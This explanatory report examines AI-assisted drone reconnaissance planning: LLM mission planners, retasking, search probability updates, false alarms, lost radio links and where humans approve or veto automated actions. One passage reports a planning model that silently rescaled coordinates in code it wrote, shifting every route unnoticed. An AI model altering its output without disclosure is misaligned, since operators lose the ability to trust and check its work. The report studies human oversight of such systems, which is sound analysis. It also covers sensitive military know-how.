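| Oil spill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.95 |

The choice of planning model made little difference. Vehicles, the closest match to rocket launchers, had the lowest success rate, but 15 missions are too few to say much about them.

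Of the 11 failures, five were planning misses, in which the model put no point near the incident and no drone flew over it. The other six were detection misses, in which a drone flew over the incident but its software didn't report it. A better camera or recognition model wouldn't prevent the planning misses. In those five cases, the model used at most 12 of the 15 available points, so Sautenkov and colleagues suggest asking it for more points.

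A mission counted as a success if at least one reported picture showed the incident. The median mission produced 37 reported pictures, and if 57 per cent were right, as in the typical wildfire mission, 16 would be false alarms. An analyst with eight minutes would have 13 seconds for each picture. Grouping the pictures would help, because neighbouring ones overlap heavily and many show the same thing.

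Every simulated map also contained an incident, so the tests don't show how many false alarms the system would raise over an empty valley. The battalion commander would need to know that before trusting the system when it reports an incident or when it reports none. The team chose the detection questions and thresholds on the same maps it used for testing, and ran each configuration only once. The incidents were artificial, and the simulation left out wind, batteries and obstacles. The system would therefore probably score below 95.7 per cent outdoors.

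In an earlier prototype, the planning model wrote its own code for dividing the routes. One model silently rescaled the coordinates before sending them, which shifted every route. Such an error would be hard to spot because, in the valley, it could move the search off the roads while the division of work between the drones still looked sensible. The team then moved the allocation into a fixed tool that the model can call but not rewrite.

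The operator has two chances to catch mistakes, by checking the points before launch and the pictures afterwards. The study had no human participants, so it provides no evidence that people would catch them. Sautenkov and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a user study.

The tests also compared visiting only the chosen points with photographing each whole map in strips. The full search would take 4.8 times as long with one drone, but only twice as long with five. Extra drones help a full search much more because there is more work to share. A commander with several drones therefore has less reason to accept the risk of a partial search.

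### A deadline that no number of drones can meet

For the burning-building missions, Sautenkov and colleagues fitted a formula for the flight time in seconds with *N* drones:

```
T(N) = 332 + 174/N
```

One drone takes 506 seconds, two take 419 and five take 367. Adding a second drone saves 87 seconds, while adding a fifth saves only nine. Of the single drone's 506 seconds, 174 can be divided among more drones. The other 332 stay the same however many drones fly, and the team attributes them mainly to the flight out and back that every drone has to make.

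If the operator wants the drones back within five minutes, or 300 seconds, the formula has no solution. Even a thousand drones would take just over 332 seconds. For a six-minute limit, the formula gives seven drones, although the team tested no more than five.

The exact limit is uncertain because a different curve, in which the time keeps falling as drones are added, fitted the results equally well. On that curve, about 14 drones would meet the five-minute deadline. Distance is a better argument for a limit, because the time cannot be shorter than a drone's flight to the farthest point and back.

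These times also exclude the computing for planning, simulation and image recognition, which took a median of 135 to 180 seconds, depending on the model, and slightly longer with more drones. Flight and computing together took 657 seconds with one drone and 533 with five, and almost all of the saving came from adding the second drone. On a real flight, some of the computing could happen while the drones are in the air.

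In the valley, the search takes much longer than the flight out, so a third drone still saves ten minutes. But if the drones launch 6 km from the valley's near end, the far end is 12 km away, which takes ten minutes to reach at 20 metres a second. No number of drones launched from there could photograph the whole valley within eight minutes. The planner should report this at once, so that the staff officer can choose a closer launch site or ask the commander for more time instead of requesting more drones.

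### When a more urgent mission takes a drone

Suppose the two borrowed drones are searching all 13 strips. After 15 minutes, brigade takes one of them to look for the crew of a crashed helicopter. Each drone has finished three strips, so seven remain. The drone still in the valley needs another 35 minutes to search them, so the whole search will take 50 minutes instead of 35. If it stops at 35 minutes, three strips will remain unsearched.

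US doctrine calls this dynamic retasking. It cancels approved requests for information, so it needs stricter approval and more attention to risk, according to an Army manual quoted by the retired brigadier general Mark Odom in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*. The diverted drone also needs airspace that nobody reserved for it. Odom thinks commanders should settle such conflicts between priorities themselves rather than leave them to their intelligence staff.

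Planning systems differ in how much a new request may disrupt. In *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024), a new task makes the planner reconsider every pending task and available robot. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) describes a method that fits new tasks in without reallocating all the old ones. *HULK* (2026) replans when new missions arrive but never interrupts a task already under way. That rule would protect the valley search, but if the whole search counted as one task, the helicopter crew would have to wait for it to finish.

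In *CC-OPI*, Liu and Zhang (2026) lock a task once a drone is carrying it out or has come within about 50 metres of it. They simulated drones delivering supplies after a disaster, with radios that reached only 250 metres. In a test with ten drones and 30 tasks, an older auction method without the lock reassigned tasks a median of 660 times per run, compared with 19 for their method. This gap exaggerates the benefit because reassignments were counted differently for the two methods. But adding the lock to their own system roughly halved the messages per completed task and slightly increased the share of tasks completed. For the valley, a sensible version of the lock would let a drone finish its current pass, which would delay the helicopter search by at most five minutes.

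In the same simulations, making tasks near their deadline harder for other drones to take over had no measurable effect on how many tasks the drones completed. Letting drones leave their usual areas for urgent tasks that no drone was handling helped more. But the completion rate fell from about 0.80 to 0.74 when the software treated tasks as emergencies from 1,500 seconds before their deadline instead of 700. Tasks in that test started with at most 1,200 seconds, so the higher threshold made every task an emergency immediately.

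Liu and Zhang's software also gives up a task once it is certain to be late. That makes sense for a delivery with a fixed deadline, but it would be a bad rule for the valley search. If a drone is lost, the full search is certain to be late, so the software would abandon it and send the remaining drone elsewhere, even though searching ten of the 13 strips would still be useful.

The diversion most directly harms the battalion commander and the soldiers who will cross the river within range of any launchers in those last three strips. They may not find out about it, because the person who moved the drone works at brigade and the valley mission may still show as running on the screen. Before anyone approves the move, the software should show how it will affect the search, such as three unsearched strips or a report 15 minutes late. It should also send the same message to the battalion.

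A less visible problem is that a platoon whose request ranks low can repeatedly lose its drone to more important missions, even if each decision is reasonable. Raising a request's rank as it waits would help, as would recording how often each unit loses a drone to another.

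## From sensor reports back to new tasks

Replanning means changing a flight plan after launch because of new information. If brigade takes a drone away in the middle of a search, somebody has to change the plan. The drones' own pictures can also be a reason to change it. A long shape under some trees needs a closer look, and finding nothing in one part of a valley makes the rest more worth searching. Replanning turns a single mission into a loop, in which reports lead to new tasks and those tasks lead to more reports.

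### Once round the loop

The loop has eight steps: task, plan, launch, collect, detect, report, assess and task again. In the valley, the commander orders the search, the planner divides the strips between the two drones, and a soldier launches them. Their cameras photograph the ground. Recognition software on one drone detects a long vehicle under trees, and the drone sends back a picture with a grid reference. The analyst thinks it could be a rocket launcher, but branches cover too much of it. The staff officer asks for a picture from the other side, and the planner adds a second visit to the route.

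Suppose the analyst needs one minute for this, the staff officer needs another, and the planner and the radio message together take a third minute. At 20 metres a second, the drone has by then flown 3.6 km further and needs three more minutes to fly back. A truck that drove off at 40 km/h when the drone first passed could be 4 km away by the time the drone returns.

A short loop on the drone avoids the delay. The software detects the vehicle, turns the camera or makes the drone circle for another view, and checks again, within about a minute and without using the radio. But the software has only the data on board. If the other drone photographed the same vehicle ten minutes ago and the analyst recognised it as a timber lorry, this drone will investigate it again.

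The long loop runs through the analyst, the staff officer and sometimes the commander. It is slower, but people can compare the report with other information and change the order itself. One way to divide the work in the valley would be this:

| Trigger for replanning | What the drone may change alone | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| A possible launcher in a picture | Camera angle, and one circle around the vehicle | Whether to give up the rest of the search to follow it |
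| A search of one part finds nothing | The order of the remaining passes | Whether to stop early or redraw the area |
| Low battery or a strong headwind | When to turn for home | Whether to accept a late report or send another drone |
| Lost radio link | Whatever the lost-link instructions allow | Whether to send a replacement |
| A friendly patrol enters the valley | Nothing, until a new restricted zone arrives | Where to draw the zone |
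| The brigade moves its river crossing | Nothing | Whether the search still has a purpose |

In the valley, only the vehicle operator may change the route, so letting the drone circle without the operator's approval would require an extra permission, preferably with a limit on the number of circles. A circle with a radius of 200 metres takes about a minute, and a drone allowed to circle any number of times might never finish the search.

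### When a search finds nothing

Suppose intelligence reports place one launcher in the valley, with a probability of 0.30 that it is in the northern sector, 0.40 in the middle and 0.30 in the south. The drones search the north first because it is closest to their launch site, and they find nothing. If the launcher was there, they had a 70 per cent chance of detecting it.

That result is information, because it makes the north less likely and the other two sectors more likely. The chance that the launcher was in the north and the drones missed it is 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.09. The middle still has 0.40 and the south 0.30. These three remaining possibilities add up to 0.79, and dividing each by 0.79 gives new probabilities of 0.11, 0.51 and 0.38. The general formula is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

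```
searched sector:     new p = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)
each other sector:   new q = q / (1 − p × d)
```

Here *p* is the old probability for the searched sector, *d* is the chance of detecting a launcher that is there, and *q* is the old probability for another sector.

The planner now sends the drones to the middle sector. Strictly, it should choose the sector where the next search is most likely to succeed, which it can find by multiplying each sector's probability by the chance of detection there. If that chance is 70 per cent everywhere, the middle scores 0.35, the south 0.27 and the north 0.08. If woods reduce the chance to 40 per cent in the middle, its score falls to 0.20 and the drones should go south.

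Suppose they search the middle and then the south, again with a 70 per cent chance of detection, and find nothing in either. The formula then gives 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, the probabilities it started with, and the planner would begin again. This is because the calculation assumes that the valley contains a launcher, when the commander wanted to find out whether it does. Adding a fourth possibility, that there is no launcher, fixes the problem. If that had a probability of 50 per cent before the flight, three empty searches raise it to 77 per cent. An accurate report would therefore say only that there are probably no launchers.

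The updated probability depends on the detection figure, which somebody has to estimate. If the drones had only a 30 per cent chance of spotting a launcher in the north, the probability that one is there should fall to 0.23 instead of 0.11. Figures from a test range, or from earlier in a war, are likely to be too high. In RBC-Ukraine's October 2026 article *"Глаза" разведки* ("The 'eyes' of reconnaissance"), the drone maker Skyeton says Russian forces now hide equipment better and use more dummies, so finding and verifying objects takes much longer than it did.

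The formula also assumes that the launcher doesn't move. If it can drive from the middle to the north after the drones have left, the north's probability should gradually rise again. Searching a sector twice also doesn't necessarily count as two independent searches, because a launcher inside a barn, for example, will stay hidden however often a drone flies over it.

### The cost of false alarms

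Recognition software also raises alerts over things that aren't launchers. Suppose the drones take 2,000 frames, of which four show a launcher. The software detects a launcher in 90 per cent of the frames that contain one, and wrongly raises an alert in 2 per cent of the others. On average, the results are:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 4 frames with a launcher | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,996 frames without one | 39.9 | 1,956.1 |

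The software classifies 98 per cent of all frames correctly, but only about 4 in 43 of its alerts, or 8 per cent, are real, because frames without a launcher far outnumber those with one. UAV-SwarmAgent's share of correct alerts was much higher, but every map in its tests contained an incident.

The arithmetic also shows why a quoted error rate needs a definition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. CSIS doesn't specify whether this is the share of alerts that are false or the share of harmless sounds that raise an alert. The first would be excellent, but in the second case most alerts could be false, since cars and birds are far more common than missiles. The difference matters because many Ukrainian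 radars stay off, to avoid attracting an attack, until there is an acoustic alert.

Having the drones photograph all 43 suspected launchers again can make the alerts much more reliable. If the software's mistakes are independent each time, about three of the real launchers and one of the false ones will raise another alert. Four in five alerts would then be correct. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A timber lorry that looks like a launcher from one side will probably still look like one from that side a minute later, so the drone should take the new picture from a different angle.

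Taking a second look at 43 alerts, at one minute per circle, would also add about 21 minutes of flying for each of the two drones. Searching all 13 strips already takes them 35 minutes, so the report would be far too late unless the software first grouped pictures of the same vehicle.

The harm from a false alert can outlast the minute spent circling. Suppose the software mistakes the timber lorry in the north for a launcher, and the planner sends the second drone for another angle. While both cameras are on the lorry, the real launcher leaves a wood in the south. The mission's records now contain a dozen alerts from the north and none from the south. If the planner ranks sectors by their number of alerts, it will send the drones north again because of the original mistake, and the new pictures will seem to support it.

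To prevent this, the planner should count repeated pictures of one vehicle as one sighting and leave a sector's probability unchanged while no camera covers it. It could also reserve part of each drone's flight time for unsearched ground, whatever alerts come in.

People's attention can follow alerts in the same way. Ukraine's Vezha system, which carries live drone video, uses AI to rank feeds with fighting or many moving vehicles above those over fairly empty fields, according to CSIS. Some ranking is unavoidable, since Ukraine's military network carried more than 75,000 video streams a day in mid-2026, according to Censor.NET's *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system* (2026). But a launcher parked under a net in a quiet field is likely to go unwatched under such a ranking.

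### The Project Convergence trials

The US Army has tested short loops in Project Convergence, its series of large field experiments. According to The Defense Post, a small drone called RAPTOR flew to a search area in 2020 while software controlled both its path and its camera. It identified a target, sent a supervisor the location and an image for positive identification, and flew back without further direction.

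At Capstone 5, the 2025 experiment at Fort Irwin in California, Army researchers tried a similar arrangement for infantry squads. The drone used aided target recognition, software that marks possible targets in sensor images for a soldier to judge. Soldiers normally watch the video themselves, often for long periods. In the trial, they controlled the drone's search through a map app the Army already uses, which also showed the drone's detections. Mathew Wilson, the programme's leader, said that the drone launched, flew to the area, searched it and passed back targets "without any further human interaction" (Lafontaine, 2025, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*).

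If Wilson's description is right, software handled every step from launch to report, while soldiers set the task and assessed the result. Sgt. Brian Ward, a squad leader who tried it, called it "a game changer". He liked being able to choose which detection to nominate for an attack, and said that the more targets it could detect, the better.

More detections help only if enough of them are real, and more sensitive recognition software usually produces more false alerts too. Lafontaine's article, which comes from the research centre's own public affairs office, gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The trial is therefore good evidence that a small drone can complete these steps alone, but it doesn't show how much checking the squad still has to do.

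Capstone 5 also tested a tool for the assessment step. Users could select a point on a shared digital map, such as an enemy tank, to see the information behind it, including any drone footage, according to NTSA's *Army experiment brings military closer to joint all-domain command control goal*. This makes it much easier to question an alert, because users can open the evidence directly from the map. The 2025 version served battalions, and the Army wanted to extend it to a whole division at the next experiment.

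That experiment, Capstone 6, took place at Fort Irwin in July 2026 and involved more than 8,500 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division. For *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), DefenseScoop interviewed more than half a dozen soldiers about the drones. None said that the drones they tested were connected to the Army's new command network. Some said they weren't, and others didn't know. The manufacturer Anduril told DefenseScoop that its Bolt-M drone was connected.

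A few interviews are not enough to establish what was connected across a division. But if these soldiers were right, their sightings had to reach the shared map some other way, presumably by voice or typing, which would lengthen the long loop. Soldiers also did most of the recognition. Some drones could track a target automatically, but identifying it depended on what the operator could make out on the video. One unit had software that let a single operator fly three drones, which freed others for different work.

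The Army called the experiment a success. In August, its evaluators were still working on the results for the command network and had none to share.

### Resolute Sentry

The Air Force Research Laboratory's Resolute Sentry software combines data from different sources into one picture of the battlefield and uses it to replan reconnaissance flights by remotely piloted aircraft. Eric Reed, the programme manager, told Osborn (2025) that the software does this in "seconds rather than minutes", reduces pilots' workload, and gives them a single screen for responding to new threats.

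Osborn, a defence journalist, writes that Resolute Sentry lets drones plan and change their missions "without needing human intervention". Reed still describes pilots responding to threats, which suggests a smaller change. He doesn't explain whether a pilot must approve each new plan.

Faster replanning may also shorten the loop by less than Reed's comparison suggests. In the valley, the analyst took a minute, the staff officer took another, and planning and radioing the new task took a third. If that last step fell to a few seconds, the new task would still take about two minutes to reach the drone. The gain is much larger when the trigger, such as a radar warning, needs no analysis, because the software can start at once.

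The programme's wider aim is to detect, recognise and track targets automatically, with the first software due in 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force eyes intelligence, surveillance, and reconnaissance (ISR) software using open-systems standards* (2025). Law's *Resolute Sentry* (December 2025) adds that the software should help aircraft survive and carry out missions autonomously. Law gives no test results, and the laboratory doesn't appear to have published any since.

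The division of work was clearer in a Lockheed Martin demonstration the same month. The company simulated fuel problems, and its AI software offered the operator several new plans within seconds. The operator picked one and the software took over again, Flightline Weekly reported. A fuel problem is an easier trigger for replanning than a possible launcher, because a gauge reading needs less interpretation than a shape under trees.

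### Navigation and planning in Ukraine

Ukraine runs this loop on a very large scale, and people still do most of the work. Its DELTA system combines drone video, intercepted messages and other reports on a shared digital map. Since January 2026, a part of DELTA named Mission Control has also recorded drone missions. By 1 October it held records of nearly 3.6 million reconnaissance missions, according to defence ministry figures cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* ("Ninefold growth"). Crews entered 1.8 million results of all kinds in September, up from about 196,000 a month at the start of the year. Much of this growth may reflect more units using the system.

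The ministry describes the process as a cycle of planning, use, analysis and the next decision. Software helps most with the analysis. A busy unit used to spend several hours filling in spreadsheets, which then went up the chain of command. Mission Control takes minutes to produce a summary that everyone from battalion to General Staff can see, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*.

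People still seem to do the planning. Each crew enters its drone type, launch point, route and mission, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. Neither announcement mentions automatic route planning.

Digi24's *Delta, cea mai puternică armă a Ucrainei*, which relays a New York Times report from August 2026, describes an attack that shows how the long loop works. After reconnaissance drones spotted a Russian soldier running between trees, an officer in an underground command post typed in the soldier's coordinates. A diamond appeared on the map for all nearby units, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, but its video and the location of the strike helped the other crews find him.

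DELTA also records the history of each target, including when it was first detected and which units have attacked it, so a crew can avoid wasting a flight on a howitzer that another unit has already destroyed. Old reports also lead to new reconnaissance tasks. Lyukov explains in *От одиночных бортов к системе* ("From single aircraft to a system") that drones return to look again at objects already on the map and to confirm the results of strikes. Text messages can lead to new tasks too. Griselda, an AI system, extracts locations from chats and intercepted Russian communications and puts them on the map, and nearby drone operators then check them.

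Automatic navigation is much more advanced than automatic planning. Ukrainian manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine in October 2026 that drones could already fly a set route to an area and return by themselves, while an operator still observed, detected and identified objects (*В ОПК рассказали, как дроны-разведчики будут летать без управления операторами*, "How reconnaissance drones will fly without operators"). They expect software to take over detection in the coming years, with the operator confirming what it finds.

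CSIS reports that automatic navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The figures are rough because they draw on interviews, including some with manufacturers. They sometimes cause confusion because they measure how well a drone reaches a target despite jamming and an unskilled operator, not how well software decides where a reconnaissance drone should search.

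Rewards can also influence that decision. *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that results in Mission Control flow automatically into a points system, in which crews earn points for verified kills and the best performers get new equipment first. A crew that confirms a wood is empty has produced useful information, but a ranking based on kills may not reward it. Over time, this could draw drones towards places where they have already found targets, much as false alerts do.

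Germany is set to become the first NATO member to use DELTA and will adapt it for its own forces, but it will not get Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). Germany would therefore have to build its own record of which searches and recognition software work.

### When the radio link fails

When a drone loses its link, the long loop stops but the short one keeps running. Some of the drones at Capstone 6 were programmed to fly back on their own when they lost contact. This is often the safest choice for the drone, but it ends the search. If a ridge is blocking the signal, the drone could instead climb until the link returns, or finish its pass and send the stored pictures later.

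People can sometimes restore the link themselves. When simulated enemy jamming disturbed the video at Capstone 6, soldiers flew the drone higher, out of the jammers' reach. When desert ridges blocked the signal, scouts carried the antenna up a hill, though one admitted this "might not be the smartest thing" because it could give away their position.

Many Ukrainian attack drones continue towards a target without a link to the operator, as long as the operator marked the target beforehand. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained that the software then follows the target and corrects the flight until impact, according to 24 Kanal's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* ("Even though the Russians are jamming communications"). Without the link, the operator cannot call off the attack if a civilian appears. Some drones can also follow a route without satellite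 navigation by comparing camera images with satellite maps, but they still need a link to report their position.

When a drone loses its radio link, the commander's picture of the valley gets older. Suppose a spur blocks the radio whenever a drone is in the far half of the valley. The drone flies 3 km into that half and 3 km back, and is out of contact for five minutes. A launcher it photographed at the start of that gap could have driven more than 3 km by the time the photo arrives.

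Jamming across the whole valley would be much worse. The drone with seven passes takes 35 minutes to fly them and another five to return from the far end, so its earliest pictures would be 40 minutes old when the analyst saw them. If the map dated each sighting by when the picture arrived, a launcher that had left half an hour earlier would appear to still be there, and the artillery might fire at whoever had since moved into the wood. The map should show when the drone took each picture.

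The planner can also make errors when a drone stops reporting. Suppose the north is empty and a drone loses contact on its way into the middle sector. If the software treats the lack of alerts as a search that found nothing, it will cut the middle's probability from 0.51 to 0.24 and raise the south's to 0.59. It will then send the other drone south, although nobody has seen any pictures of the middle. Until the pictures arrive, the planner should leave the probabilities unchanged and mark the middle as unreported.

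## Where a human decides

Some decisions about the valley are for people to make, such as whether to give up the search to follow a possible launcher, or whether to accept a late report. But "a person decides" can mean that the commander has five minutes and a map, or only ten seconds and a button marked "OK".

A checkpoint is a point in the process where a person can approve, change or stop what the software proposes. Four things define it: who the person is, what they see, how long they have, and what happens if they do nothing. Designers can easily neglect the last of these if they assume the operator is always at the screen and paying attention.

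The table answers these questions for the valley, with the checkpoints in order. The drones are unarmed, so the weapon belongs to the artillery.

| Checkpoint | What the person sees | Who decides | Time available | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back the order | The mission specification in plain words, with the village zone on a map | Staff officer | About a minute | The planner waits |
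| Approving the plan | The routes, any skipped strips and the time of the last image | Commander | About a minute | The drones stay on the ground |
| Launch | Battery, radio link and people near the drone | Vehicle operator | Until the plan is out of date | The drone stays on the ground |
| Replanning | The old and new routes, and what the change costs | Vehicle operator, or the commander if the deadline or village zone would change | 30 seconds | The drone keeps to the old plan |
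| Confirming a target | The pictures, when the drone took them, and the grid reference | Analyst | Part of the eight minutes set aside for analysis | The report lists the vehicle as unconfirmed |
| Releasing a weapon | The target, the evidence and any people nearby | The officer in charge of the artillery | As long as the officer needs | Nobody fires |
| Aborting | The drone's position and the rest of its plan | Vehicle operator, staff officer or commander | Any time | The mission continues |

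Aborting differs from the rest because no request appears on the screen. Somebody has to notice the problem unprompted.

Keeping to the old plan is not always safe either. A drone with a failing battery may crash while it waits for permission to turn back, so it should turn home if nobody answers. But if nobody answers a request to fire a weapon, the software should hold fire, even though waiting may let a launcher escape, because nobody can undo a mistaken strike.

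### Ten levels of automation

Engineers often describe these arrangements with a scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles remotely. In 2011 Heffner and Hassaine, in *Towards Intelligent Operator Interfaces in Support of Autonomous UVS Operations*, applied a later version of the scale to drones. In simpler words, its levels are:

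1. The person does everything without help.
2. The software lists all the options.
3. The software narrows them down to a few.
4. The software suggests one.
5. The software carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The software carries it out unless the person objects within a set time.
7. The software acts, then always informs the person.
8. The software acts, and informs the person only if asked.
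9. The software acts, and its own rules determine whether it informs the person.
10. The software acts and ignores the person.

The most important step is from level 5, where the system acts only if a human approves, to level 6, where it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a set time. Heffner and Hassaine call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception".

Each level applies to one task, and a drone mission contains many, so Heffner and Hassaine distinguish between gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. When a drone needs a new task in flight, they would let software gather the information automatically and pass it on for analysis unless the operator intervenes. But they would require approval before the drone acts, because a new route can have legal and safety consequences. The test bed in *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory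 Control* (2005) instead set separate levels for allocation, route planning, image analysis and weapon control.

The scale does not account for what the person sees. Approving a route counts as level 5 whether the screen shows a map with every skipped strip marked or only a box that reads "Plan 7 ready".

### The Canadian table

The Canadian team behind the 2009 NATO experiment worked out what several of these levels would mean for each member of a drone crew. At level 1, according to St-Onge's slides, people do the work and the software offers only simple help, such as copying and pasting parts of the order. This is how the software would behave at the three higher levels they describe:

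| Crew member | Level 5: wait for approval | Level 6: proceed after a veto window | Level 7: act, then inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission commander | Divides the order into tasks, which the commander checks and forwards | Forwards the tasks when time runs out | Forwards them at once, then displays them |
| Vehicle operator | Converts the order for the ground control station; the operator checks it and sends it to the aircraft | Sends it when time runs out | Sends it at once, then displays it |
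| Payload operator, reconnaissance | Tracks objects the operator has detected and drafts reports, which the operator checks and sends | Sends the report when time runs out | Sends it at once, then displays it |
| Payload operator, attack | Picks the likeliest target; the operator confirms it, then separately authorises the weapon's release | Attacks when time runs out | Attacks at once, then informs the operator |

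The mission commander in this table leads the drone crew and is not the battalion commander who gave the order. The payload operator points the camera and controls any weapon.

These were design options. The 2009 prototype had no human crew and ran at level 9. St-Onge noted that "a considerable psychological barrier" to automating drones remained. The last row of the table suggests that some of this reluctance was reasonable.

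In that row, the same rule lets the system send a report or fire a weapon if nobody answers in time. The crew can correct a wrong report if they notice it before anybody acts on it. The slides don't specify how much time to allow for an answer in either case.

For close air support, the team's diagram adds a check outside the crew. The software sends its target to the troops on the ground, compares it with the target they reported, and waits for clearance to attack. This check is probably a better safeguard than asking the payload operator to click twice, because the troops may see something the drone's camera cannot.

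### One changed setting in the valley

Suppose the software has translated the valley order and drawn the restricted zone around the wrong Novo Selo, 80 km away. Just as the tasks appear on the screen, the staff officer acting as mission commander gets a two-minute call from brigade about the airspace.

At level 5, the tasks wait while the officer is on the phone. The officer then hangs up, looks at the map and may notice that the village has no zone around it. The delay takes up two of the few minutes available before launch. At level 6, with a 60-second window, the software forwards the tasks halfway through the call. At level 7, it forwards them before the officer picks up the phone.

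At level 5, the officer decides, even if the officer approves carelessly. At level 6, if the window runs out, the mission proceeds without the officer having made a decision about the village, though the log may record "no objection". The person who chose level 6 and a 60-second window decided to allow this, and may have been a contractor who had never heard of the valley. The log should therefore distinguish an approval from an expired window, and the mission specification should state who may change the level.

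A later checkpoint doesn't necessarily make up for a missing earlier one. If the staff officer's tasks are automated at level 7 and the vehicle operator's at level 5, the operator still approves the route before the drone moves. The operator might spot a route that runs into a hillside but may not know which Novo Selo the commander meant.

A veto window also gives the operator less time for each request when several arrive together. Suppose five arrive at once, each with a 60-second window, and the operator needs 20 seconds to check each one. The operator checks three, and the other two proceed unchecked. If each clock started only when the operator opened the request, all five would be checked, but the last would wait 80 seconds, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 1.6 km.

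Jamming makes silence even harder to interpret. If the drone times the objection period itself and its request never reaches the ground, the period will end without anybody having seen the request. An objection made in time can also be lost on the way to the drone. The drone should start the countdown only after the ground control station reports that the request is on the screen. It should continue only after the station confirms that nobody objected, so that a broken link doesn't count as consent.

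An MIT experiment for Boeing suggests why designers still favor veto windows. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had one operator at a time supervise four simulated drones attacking a list of targets under time pressure, and compared four levels of automation. Management by exception, in which the system acts unless the operator vetoes it, performed best on several measures, but drones also mistakenly destroyed friendly targets more often.

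Another level of help forecast when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. Operators performed worst with this help because they tried to perfect all four drones' schedules when they only needed to fix the next few minutes. Showing people more at a checkpoint can therefore make their decisions worse. Mitchell and colleagues also found that most of the drones' waiting time came from operators losing track of events. They concluded that this limits how many vehicles one person can supervise, whatever the software does.

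People can also lose track of the software's setting. Heffner and Hassaine warn of this "mode confusion", which has contributed to the loss of aircraft. A staff officer who believes the software is at level 5 may think it safe to take a phone call. If it is really at level 6, the plan may go ahead during the call because the officer did not veto it.

### Plays and the IMPACT trials

A person starts a play by choosing a named manoeuvre, and the software fills in the details. The term "play" comes from American football, in which a team rehearses a set of moves and the quarterback calls one by name.

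The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the best-documented military project of this kind, IMPACT, which put one operator in charge of simulated air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. To have a building watched from the air, the operator chooses "air surveillance" and the building. The software recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel and conditions, and calculates the quickest route around any no-fly zones. The operator can change these choices, for example by picking a different sensor if visibility is poor, and then confirms the play. An operator who wants more control can build a play almost from scratch or steer a vehicle by hand.

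Most plays therefore work at about level 5, but the operator sets the aim before seeing any suggestion. A crew can also learn in training what each play does, which is harder with free-form orders to a language model. But an order may not fit any play. If the valley search play has no way to enter "except the quarry", the operator has to notice this and add the exception by hand.

*Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) concluded that the approach supported "effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles". The main trial had eight participants with military experience, 12 vehicles and 25 plays. Each participant worked through four one-hour missions, two with IMPACT and two with a system that had no plays. They performed better with IMPACT on several measures, needed fewer mouse clicks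 and rated it more usable.

The figure of 12 vehicles covers only moving the vehicles and giving them tasks. A separate sensor operator, played by a member of the research team, interpreted the camera images, so the analyst would still be needed in the valley. Eight people in a simulator are also too few to show how often an operator would call the wrong play.

The trial also gave participants a choice of mouse, touchscreen and voice. Of 388 plays, they called three by voice and none by touch. The speech software got about 23 per cent of the words wrong even when people used phrases it was built to recognise. Current speech recognition should do much better, so this is weak evidence against the voice commands in the Pentagon's Orchestrator contest. But participants readily used voice to ask questions, such as which vehicle could reach a place fastest. Letting people question a proposal before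 they approve it would help at any checkpoint.

Two participants who called plays by voice didn't confirm them straight away and moved on to other plays. Those calls took an average of 14 minutes to complete. Waiting for approval is usually the safe choice, but in the valley such a delay would take more than a third of the 40 minutes. The software should remind the operator about an unconfirmed play, and alert somebody else if the operator doesn't respond.

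Researchers have also used plays with real vehicles. At Fort Campbell in November 2021, a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested whether one person could direct a swarm of physical and simulated robots. The swarm commander chose a play and could make "minor adjustments to it, like a quarterback would in the NFL", according to a project researcher quoted in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports that a single commander could deploy the swarm and achieve the mission's goals. The evaluation involved only two commanders, both trained members of the project team, and an ordinary staff officer might find the task much harder.

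### The Lockheed Martin and Scout AI demonstrations

People made decisions at different points in two recent company demonstrations. In Lockheed Martin's, a person chose between options during the flight. In Scout AI's, a person gave the order and software apparently did the rest, including an attack.

In its test with simulated fuel problems, Lockheed Martin's development unit, Skunk Works, flew a Stalker XE drone (Lockheed Martin, *Skunk Works Showcases AI-driven A-UAV Demonstration*, 2025). Within seconds, the software offered plans that included sending the Stalker home and transferring its mission to a second drone (iHLS, *No Need to Panic*). Operators saw the options through a chat assistant (Lockheed Martin, 2025). After the operator chose, the software gave the Stalker's remaining tasks to a modified Alta X drone (DroneXL, 2026).

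This falls between two levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The software narrowed the options to a few, as at level 3, but also carried out the operator's choice, as at level 5. iHLS doesn't report a time limit for the choice or what the drone would have done if the operator had not answered. With a real fuel problem, these details would matter more than how fast the options appeared.

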